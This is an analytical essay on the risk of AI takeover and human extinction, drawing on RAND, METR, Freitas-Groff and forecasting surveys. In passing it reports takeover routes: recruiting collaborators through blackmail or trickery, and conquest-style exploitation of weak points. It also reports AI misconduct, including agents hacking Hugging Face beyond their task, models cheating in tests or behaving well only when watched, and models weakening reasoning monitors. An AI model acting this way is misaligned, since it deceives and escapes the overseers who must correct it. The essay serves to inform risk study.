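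The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication but removed nothing. Their reasoning matters more for the future than their verdict. If the risk is low because models aren't capable enough, it will rise as models improve, unless safeguards or alignment improve too.

That change may come soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it didn't have enough hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

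Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as a gap between capability and control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the formula can't produce a number. A growing gap between them wouldn't prove that a catastrophe was close, because the safeguards might have been much stronger than necessary to begin with. METR's judgement is roughly that C_AI was still small in July 2026 and C_control was weaker than it should have been.

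### Whether AI could kill everyone

AI systems could take over without killing everyone, so the claim that a takeover would cause extinction needs a further argument. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes how three researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the extinction risk in 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to refute it by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried.

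They concluded that even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. An AI system would therefore also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The report found that ordinary global warming was unlikely to kill everyone, but that deliberate production of extremely strong greenhouse gases might. This would require an enormous industrial effort, which would be hard to hide.

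According to the report, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. No current system comes close to having all four.

RAND's reasoning is good evidence that a sudden attack would probably leave survivors, but weaker evidence that people would survive what followed a takeover. Isolation and early detection protect people who can still fight back, but AI systems that already controlled industry could spend decades killing the survivors and wouldn't have to hide the factories they used. They might also kill everyone without intending to, if what they were building made the planet unlivable. The analysis also covers only dangers that people already understand.

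Sienicki and Sienicki break the route to extinction into steps, each of which needs its own evidence. A hazard arises, such as a misaligned agent or a person misusing AI, it causes real damage, the damage spreads worldwide, attempts to stop it fail, and efforts to survive or recover fail. The July incident is evidence for the first step but only weak evidence for the second, since a maintainer stopped the worst attack. Safeguards that block a later step would reduce the risk from that route, but people would still have to check other routes. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability.

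If the chance of AI takeover is Carlsmith's original 5 per cent and one takeover in ten kills everyone, the chance of extinction is 0.5 per cent. That is still more than four times the ceiling on natural extinction risk of 1 in 870 per century, which is inferred from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived. For the risk from AI to fall below the ceiling of 1 in 8,700 inferred from the survival of the genus *Homo*, fewer than about 1 in 435 takeovers would have to end in extinction. The obstacles RAND describes make extinction less likely than takeover, but they don't justify that much confidence that some people would survive a takeover. Most of the uncertainty in this comparison comes from the 5 per cent estimate.

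### The case that people will stay in control

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are sceptical of the takeover story, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

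If they are right, agents may become brilliant at mathematics and coding but stay mediocre at politics or running an organisation. People would also have more time to notice and fix mistakes. METR's finding that Mythos 5 made poor choices in open-ended research is consistent with this view.

Narayanan and Kapoor addressed control more directly in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think companies have strong reasons not to give important jobs to agents they can't rely on, so an agent would have to prove itself in less important jobs first. Companies can also restrict what an agent has access to, and without access to anything important it can't do much damage, however clever it is. They can keep records of what it does and build in ways to stop it, and they already use controls like these on employees and other software.

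Some of these arguments have good replies. Developers do sell unreliable agents, including models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs, although giving such a model a coding task is very different from giving it control of a power station. A good record in minor jobs is weaker evidence if the agent behaved well only because it expected someone to grade it. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is less reassuring because success at hacking, one of the most useful skills for a takeover, is easy to check.

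Critics also doubt that adoption will be slow. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argued that many people had started using AI at work without waiting for their institutions to approve it. AI companies can also use their newest models internally long before anyone else adopts them. AISI drew a similar lesson from the July incident, warning that agents used in internal research or given privileged access could cause harm. Even slow adoption wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because that happens through adoption at any speed.

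Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The July incident partly supports their view, since a careful volunteer and routine security monitoring stopped the worst of it. But AISI thought several of the attempts had come close to succeeding, and that human vigilance might not be enough to stop a more capable agent.

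## Comparing AI to arriving aliens, conquerors and asteroids

People often reason about AI takeover by comparing AI to aliens on their way to Earth, conquerors such as Cortés, or an approaching asteroid. Each resembles AI in some ways, but some of the differences change the conclusion.

### A message from space

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI to arriving aliens in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article in The Independent. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people probably wouldn't just tell it to call when it got here. But they thought this was more or less how people were treating AI, and they saw little serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes.

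Russell used a similar story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). According to a reader's review on Goodreads, the aliens in his version would land in thirty to fifty years. Russell thought superintelligent AI was much more likely to arrive than aliens, and pointed out that people can influence AI. According to the economist Robin Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell guessed that superintelligent AI would take about eighty years to arrive.

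By September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as ABC News (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*. According to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), he also told ABC that it was fair to compare creating superintelligence to summoning an alien species, and that it was scary to think about an alien mind we don't fully understand.

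A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay called *An Alien Mind* (2026). Apart from the title, he uses the comparison only at the end, where he hopes that progress brought about by "an alien intellect exceeding our own" won't leave people behind. Most of the essay explains why AI is hard to understand. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and he calls the result "grown more than designed".

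In 2014, Hawking and his colleagues worried that people weren't preparing for advanced AI that was already on its way. Later, Coxon worried that people were choosing to build it, and Pachocki worried that they didn't understand it well enough.

None of these versions can be based on evidence about how aliens behave, because nobody has met any. Hawking based his fear of aliens on human history. In Truthdig's *Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About Aliens*, he predicts that a visit would go much as Columbus's landing in America went for the Native Americans. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, noted that Hawking's warnings about aliens and AI could together imply that we should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior AI. But the alien comparison adds little for anyone who already fears AI because of what Europeans did in the Americas, since it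 rests largely on the same history.

### How far the alien comparison holds

Arriving aliens and advanced AI could both be more capable than people and have different goals from them, but most of their other features differ. The table also includes an asteroid.

| Feature | Arriving aliens | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Formed without us | None | Partly learned from people |
| Who decides whether it comes | The aliens | Nobody | Companies, governments and customers |
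| Chance to examine it first | Little or none | Good, with telescopes | Good, but models may recognise tests |
| What it needs from people | Nothing | Nothing | Chips, electricity and repairs |
| Response to defences | Can adapt | None | Can adapt if capable enough |
| Who gains from its approach | Nobody on Earth | Nobody | Developers, investors and users |

Aliens who could cross interstellar space would be far ahead of us from the day they arrived. AI has overtaken people at some tasks but is still worse at others, which gives people time to study weaker systems before stronger ones exist. But as Pachocki notes, AI doesn't have to surpass every human ability to be very dangerous, only enough of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the essay, adds that an AI system could be bad at many things but good enough at AI research to fix its own weaknesses.

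The biggest difference between AI and aliens is probably where their aims come from. Today's language models learn a great deal about what people value from vast amounts of human writing, and they can often act accordingly. In Lit Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*, an extract from a book by Bryan Walsh, the AI safety researcher Allison Duettmann says that an AI system "doesn't share intuition with us, or history or anything". That describes an alien better than it describes these models.

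But an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Pachocki warns that because AI comes from such a different process than people do, nobody can assume it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would. He gives the example of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face earlier in 2026. They kept to a rule against manipulating people, but otherwise went beyond their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. An alien would have no reason to keep even that rule. Training on human data makes complete indifference to people less likely, but it can leave gaps that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

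Further training can also undo good behaviour. Pachocki says that if developers take a model that seems to have good values and train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its reasoning until those goals seem acceptable.

People can test an AI system thousands of times before releasing it, which they couldn't do with an approaching alien fleet. OpenAI's main method for checking how its models behave in new situations is to read the reasoning they write out while solving a problem. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. He says models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning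 and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal workings can help.

AI also runs in data centres that people build, power and repair, so people could in principle switch it off. To keep running without people, an AI system would first need machines that could do that work, which was one of RAND's four conditions for AI to cause human extinction. Switching AI off could become impractical much sooner if hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on it.

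The alien message makes it certain that somebody is coming and gives a rough date, but there is no comparable certainty about superintelligence. Russell's figure of eighty years would have put its arrival around 2100, Coxon's warning was about the next few years, and many people doubt both. Some of the calm that the 2014 article criticised may therefore come from doubt about whether or when superintelligence will arrive, rather than from carelessness about a danger people believe in.

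Another difference is that people can decide to slow AI down. According to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, agreed publicly that month that AI development needed to slow. Competition makes this hard. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he stresses that this doesn't mean he thinks researchers collectively should speed up greatly. In this respect AI is worse than an alien invasion, because nobody would compete to make the aliens arrive sooner.

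The case for preparing early holds despite these differences, and it is stronger for AI because preparation can change what arrives. The worry about losing control to something more capable also still applies, although it depends on whether testing and oversight keep up. The comparison gives little support to the idea that AI's aims must be as foreign as an alien's, and none to the idea that its arrival is beyond our control. It also leaves out that people could use other AI systems against a misaligned one, provided they could trust them, whereas they would face aliens alone. Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

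### An asteroid with a known path

Tegmark switched from aliens to an asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a 2023 essay for Time. He asked readers to suppose that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He cited a survey that had found a similar level of concern among AI researchers, but he saw nothing like the rush to act that you might expect if the threat were an asteroid. The title refers to a 2021 film in which two astronomers struggle to get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously.

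If a 10 per cent chance of extinction from an asteroid deserves a serious response, so does the same chance from AI, because everyone would die in either case. The comparison supports this narrow point well, but it is less useful for working out what the 10 per cent means or what the response should be.

An asteroid's path is largely settled, so the probability of an impact reflects what astronomers don't yet know about that path. More observations usually push the figure towards zero or 100 per cent. In February 2025 NASA briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1 per cent. Within a week, better measurements of its orbit had cut that to almost zero.

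The risk from AI depends much more on what people do next. In the ABC transcript, Amodei objects that quoting a 10 per cent chance makes it sound like a roll of the dice, and prefers to think of a fork between safer and more dangerous paths. His point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that companies and governments act carefully, which leaves a 2 per cent risk, and a 20 per cent chance that they don't, which leaves a 42 per cent risk. The overall risk is:

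0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.42 = 0.10

That is the same 10 per cent risk as the asteroid's, but telescope observations could narrow down only the asteroid's. Knowing how to get onto the safer path would be most useful.

In 2022 NASA practised deflecting an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless one, and changed its orbit. The same physics would apply to a dangerous asteroid, because asteroids have no aims and can't react. AI developers can practise on weaker models too, but a stronger model might behave differently, or behave well only while somebody is testing it.

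Nobody profits from an approaching asteroid, although in the film *Don't Look Up* a technology billionaire persuades the US government to abandon a mission to deflect a comet so that his company can mine it. AI companies do make money from the technology that might be dangerous, and their customers benefit too. Deflecting an asteroid would only require paying for the mission, while stopping AI would also mean giving up new medicines and other benefits. A slower response is therefore easier to justify for AI than for an asteroid, but the profits also give companies a reason to play down the danger.

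In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), the journalist Steven Poole ranks asteroids, supervolcanoes, solar storms, nuclear winter and biowarfare as bigger worries than AI, and compares putting probabilities on AI doom to playing darts blindfolded. Nobody has an agreed way to calculate those probabilities, but that also makes it harder to be sure they are low. The long-run chance of an impact by an asteroid over 10 km across is at most about 1 in 2.5 million per century. Anyone who ranks such an impact above human extinction from AI has to be confident that the risk from AI is even smaller, and that confidence is hard to justify if, as Poole suggests, the probabilities are guesses.

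Poole's ranking is easier to defend for lesser disasters, which he includes if they would give billions of people a very bad few decades. A very large volcanic eruption could do that and is far more likely than a giant impact.

### Conquerors and their allies

Unlike alien invasions, conquests have happened. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued from three of them that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly, even with few resources, little knowledge of the place and technology that is better but not enormously so. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom.

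*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, describes how Cortés and Pizarro conquered much bigger societies. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and took control of the Inca command structure by capturing the ruler. Both found a few weak points and used them to turn a society's own people and institutions against it.

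An AI system might be able to take over without fighting most of the world's eight billion people. This undermines one common reason for dismissing AI takeover, which is that an AI system couldn't beat them all. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were local people with their own reasons for wanting the empire gone. Pachocki expects some AI agents to find human collaborators through bargaining, trickery or blackmail.

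Treating these conquests as forecasts has several problems, however. European diseases killed huge numbers of people in the Americas and weakened both empires. Disease gave the Portuguese no comparable help in the Indian Ocean, but they mostly took ports and sea routes and left the large inland states standing. The conquerors were also people, with bodies, long experience of war and a kingdom behind them. People build AI systems and have a chance to test them in advance or switch them off, whereas the Aztecs had no such control over Cortés.

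The famous cases are also famous because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland from the coast of Florida with about 300 men and weapons like those of the successful conquerors. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and local resistance destroyed the expedition, and only four of its members reached Mexico. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* deliberately collects cases where things went badly for the weaker side, so its long list can show that takeovers happen in many ways, but not how often a more capable newcomer fails.

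Two of its less dramatic examples may fit AI better. The British East India Company began as a trading firm. As it won battles, made alliances and gained the right to collect taxes, it acquired its own army and came to rule much of India. In 1644, after rebels captured Beijing, a Ming dynasty general let the Manchu army through the Great Wall to help defeat them. The Manchus stayed and founded their own dynasty. In both cases, some of the people who lost power had first found the newcomers useful, as people now find AI useful.

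Conquered peoples usually lost power without dying out, although many suffered terrible losses. Their survival is only weak evidence that AI takeover would end in disempowerment more often than human extinction. Conquerors generally wanted workers and taxpayers, but an AI system that could automate the work would lack that reason to keep people alive.

### What happened to other species

Bostrom compared people facing superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on them. Carlsmith thought a similar argument about chimpanzees was suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

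Invaders can wipe out native species without being much smarter than them, as rats and brown tree snakes have done on islands. The rats and snakes had abilities that the local animals had never faced, and they bred fast. AI systems can also be copied quickly, so this comparison deserves some attention even from people who doubt that intelligence alone brings power.

Good forecasters often start with how frequently similar things have happened, then adjust for what is different. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked for past cases that could supply such a starting point for estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's available resources that AI would control. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people.

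One of Freitas-Groff's reference classes consisted of invasive species and species much more intelligent than those before them. After humans spread around the world, about half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) died out. If humans are the only suitable case, the starting probability is 50 per cent. But other great apes are also intelligent, and as far as he knew, none of them had caused an extinction. Counting all eight great ape species divides the figure by eight, and counting all 450 primate species divides it by 450. He also counted by genus, the group above species, which divides the figure by four for great apes and 72 for primates.

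| Losses counted | Humans only | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species projected to die out within 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

Every column uses the same extinctions, so whether AI looks alarming depends on whether the right model for it is a person, an average ape or an average primate. The extinction records don't show which. I would be wary of the last column, because superhuman AI would presumably resemble a human more than a lemur in the relevant ways. The figures for invasive mammals were also low. Each newly introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

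Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, but Freitas-Groff assumed that AI would act faster. He therefore used estimates of computing power to convert fifty years of AI into the equivalent amount of human time.

### Inventions that haven't killed everyone

Previous inventions supplied another starting point. Many have seemed threatening and none has caused human extinction, but a run of safe inventions doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff began with a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which acts as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a safe invention. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is:

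P = 0.5 / (n + 1)

This gives about 6 per cent with seven inventions and about 0.6 per cent with 81. Those are roughly the ends of his range, which depended on whether he counted broad categories of invention or individual ones. Another equally common assumption, that every probability is equally likely beforehand, would give 1 / (n + 2), or 11 per cent with seven inventions and 1.2 per cent with 81. The data can't be used to choose between these assumptions, because anyone alive to count will always find zero extinctions.

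His other classes were known threats to human survival, product defects, existing AI systems, and governments and companies. He averaged the figures within each class, giving less weight to those he found less convincing.

| Reference class | Average for extinction by 2070 | Average for control by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | Not estimated |
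| Previous inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% |

Freitas-Groff averaged across all the classes in two ways, which gave ranges of about 0.03 to 4 per cent for extinction and 16 to 26 per cent for control. He concluded that the danger from AI is more than a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but that most reference classes don't support a probability of doom above 50 per cent.

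Some entries are a poor match for what they are supposed to measure. A car recall, for example, is very different from human extinction. The 30.5 per cent average for control must also be wrong, because it is below the lowest estimate that went into it, 34.3 per cent. Correcting it would raise the figure for control, so the mistake doesn't explain why control came out so far ahead.

### Why control came out likelier than extinction

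In the species class, which Freitas-Groff trusted most, extinction averaged 6.7 per cent and control 6.0 per cent. Control's large lead comes from the other classes, which count very different things for extinction and for control.

Hardly anything qualifies for the extinction classes, since people have survived every threat so far and the estimated risks from asteroids and exploding stars are tiny. The control classes include common things. Government spending as a share of the economy, for example, indicates how much large organisations control compared with individuals, and the share of work that machines could do indicates how much of the economy might run on AI.

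Neither has to happen against anyone's wishes. An AI that runs a warehouse exactly as its owner wants could count towards AI's share of the economy, but that isn't AI takeover. Freitas-Groff recognises that his measure is broader than existential risk, since AI control might even leave humanity better off. He expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between his figures for extinction and control.

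An expected 20 per cent share of resources could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of them, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling them all. The first might look like today's economy with more automation, while the second would be a serious risk of takeover. Freitas-Groff's figures are therefore decent evidence that AI could control a lot without killing everyone, but they don't show that takeover has a 16 to 26 per cent chance.

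Critics of this kind of forecasting call it reference-class tennis, because each side can keep answering with the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a high or low estimate requires.

The class of known extinction threats gives a risk of about 1 in 18,600 by 2070. This is close to the upper limit on natural extinction risk inferred from the survival of the genus *Homo*, about 1 in 17,400 over fifty years. The match is unsurprising, because the class includes asteroids, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, so using it more or less assumes that AI is about as dangerous as they are. The species class gives about 1 in 15, more than a thousand times higher. Freitas-Groff gives this class more weight and suggests that AI, as an agent, is likely to do more damage than an accident. That seems a good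 reason to prefer the species class, though its figures vary by a factor of 450 depending on which primates are counted.

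## How experts and forecasters rank the threats

Freitas-Groff's reference classes give estimates of about 0.03 to 4 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. In surveys, people who have studied the risks or have a record of forecasting well typically rank AI far above natural hazards, but they disagree widely about how large the risk from AI is. None of the main surveys gives a figure for alien invasion.

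### The main estimates

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. The median for natural pandemics was 0.05 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high.

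Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are one person's judgement. He started from roughly even odds that machines will outperform people at almost everything within a century. He put the overall risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10, which implies about a 1 in 5 chance if machines do reach that level. The 1 in 10 figure already allows for the precautions he expects people to take. Nearly all of his natural risk comes from supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. He puts asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000 and exploding stars at 1 in a billion.

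Ord warns that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the natural one three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 100 times the natural risk. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He described changes in both directions for AI, and did not give a new table.

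The third set of figures below comes from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, who took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| | 2008 survey | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Conference attendees | One philosopher | 89 superforecasters |
| Endpoint | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
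| Horizon | 2100 | About 2120 | 2100 |
| AI | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 |
| Engineered disease | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Natural hazards | 1 in 2,000 (disease only) | 1 in 10,000 (without disease) | 1 in 23,000 (without disease) |
| Aliens | Not on the list | No entry | No separate question |
| All causes | 1 in 5 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 100 |

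Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think it is about 5 times as dangerous. Their estimates are closer for nuclear war and natural hazards, where Ord thinks nuclear war is 10 times as dangerous and the superforecasters think it is 17 times as dangerous. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with its organisers, says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between hazards, which is roughly true of the second comparison but not the first.

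Some people rate the risk from AI much lower. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2120, which would put AI below natural hazards on either Ord's figures or the superforecasters'.

Bostrom included aliens among the slow declines in his 2002 list but gave no probability. Ord briefly discusses contact with aliens in his book but leaves them out of the table. In the tournament, an invasion would presumably count as a cause that doesn't arise from human activity. If so, the superforecasters' median for invasion can't be higher than 1 in 23,000, their median for all such causes. It could be far lower, and the estimates based on arrival times suggest that it should be.

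### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the institute's founders, had found in earlier research funded by US intelligence that a small group of volunteers consistently forecast better than their peers. The tournament included 89 of these superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. There was no panel of specialists in asteroids, volcanoes or the search for aliens.

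Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams, where superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. The organisers paid prizes for good written explanations.

The organisers could not pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, since nobody will know the answers in time, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Participants who did this best tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088 per cent, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community that talks about forecasts a lot, so their high scores could reflect knowing each other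 well.

The medians below come from Hadshar and from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the results. The specialists are the experts on each subject, and only about 30 were experts on AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
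| Any cause kills over 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leads to extinction | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' ranking depends on whether the threat is killing a tenth of humanity or all of it. They gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing a tenth, about twice the chance they gave AI, but thought it only a fifth as likely as AI to kill everyone. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for killing a tenth gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe on that scale would end in extinction. This is about 18 per cent for AI, 9 per cent for natural hazards and 2 per cent for nuclear war. The figure for AI may be higher than for nuclear war because a hostile AI system might go on looking for survivors after a war would have stopped.

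The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural hazards add up to about 0.47 per cent, less than half of the 1 per cent they gave for extinction from any cause. Some of the gap could come from dangers they weren't asked about. The figures are also medians, which don't have to add up to the total, and people are often inconsistent about very small probabilities.

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers' time between the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every version of the question, except that, after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. A superforecaster who thought extinction from AI very unlikely could still favour spending the next dollar on AI, because so little money was going there.

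### Why four months of debate changed so little

The superforecasters who doubted that AI would kill everyone mostly pointed to practical difficulties like those RAND later described. They added that an AI system would gain little from hunting down people in remote places. Participants who were more worried replied that AI could use many methods, some not yet invented, and might only have to succeed once. Both sides read these arguments but hardly changed their minds.

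Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

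That evidence has another possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years. That view does less to explain why someone would overestimate other people's worry. The paper's abstract doesn't report a test of whether sceptics also searched for evidence that suited them.

Some participants have given more ordinary reasons. By the time the two groups met, they had been working for months and many had lost interest. They exchanged written comments, often with people they knew only by username, and feedback could take more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

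In a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023, the organisers brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were worried about it, and had them look for the source of their disagreement. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began, with the sceptics putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 per cent and the worried group at about 20 per cent. Over a thousand years, though, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe and lasting harm, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come. Even the sceptics' thousand-year estimate is far higher than the chance of an asteroid impact like Chicxulub over the same period, which is at most about 1 in 250,000.

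### Which group has been more accurate

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

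The experts' greater accuracy about AI may not mean that they understand it better. They may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and progress in AI was fast. Climate experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

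Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Neither result helps much in judging the extinction forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks.

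Benjamin Todd found a similar pattern when he scored 18 months of more recent AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would solve only 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

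Forecasters who misjudge how fast AI advances may still be right about its danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human workers, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Agreeing about speed would therefore probably have left a sixfold gap between the two groups. They disagreed mostly about what would happen once such systems existed, and scores on mathematics benchmarks are little evidence of that.

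### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad.

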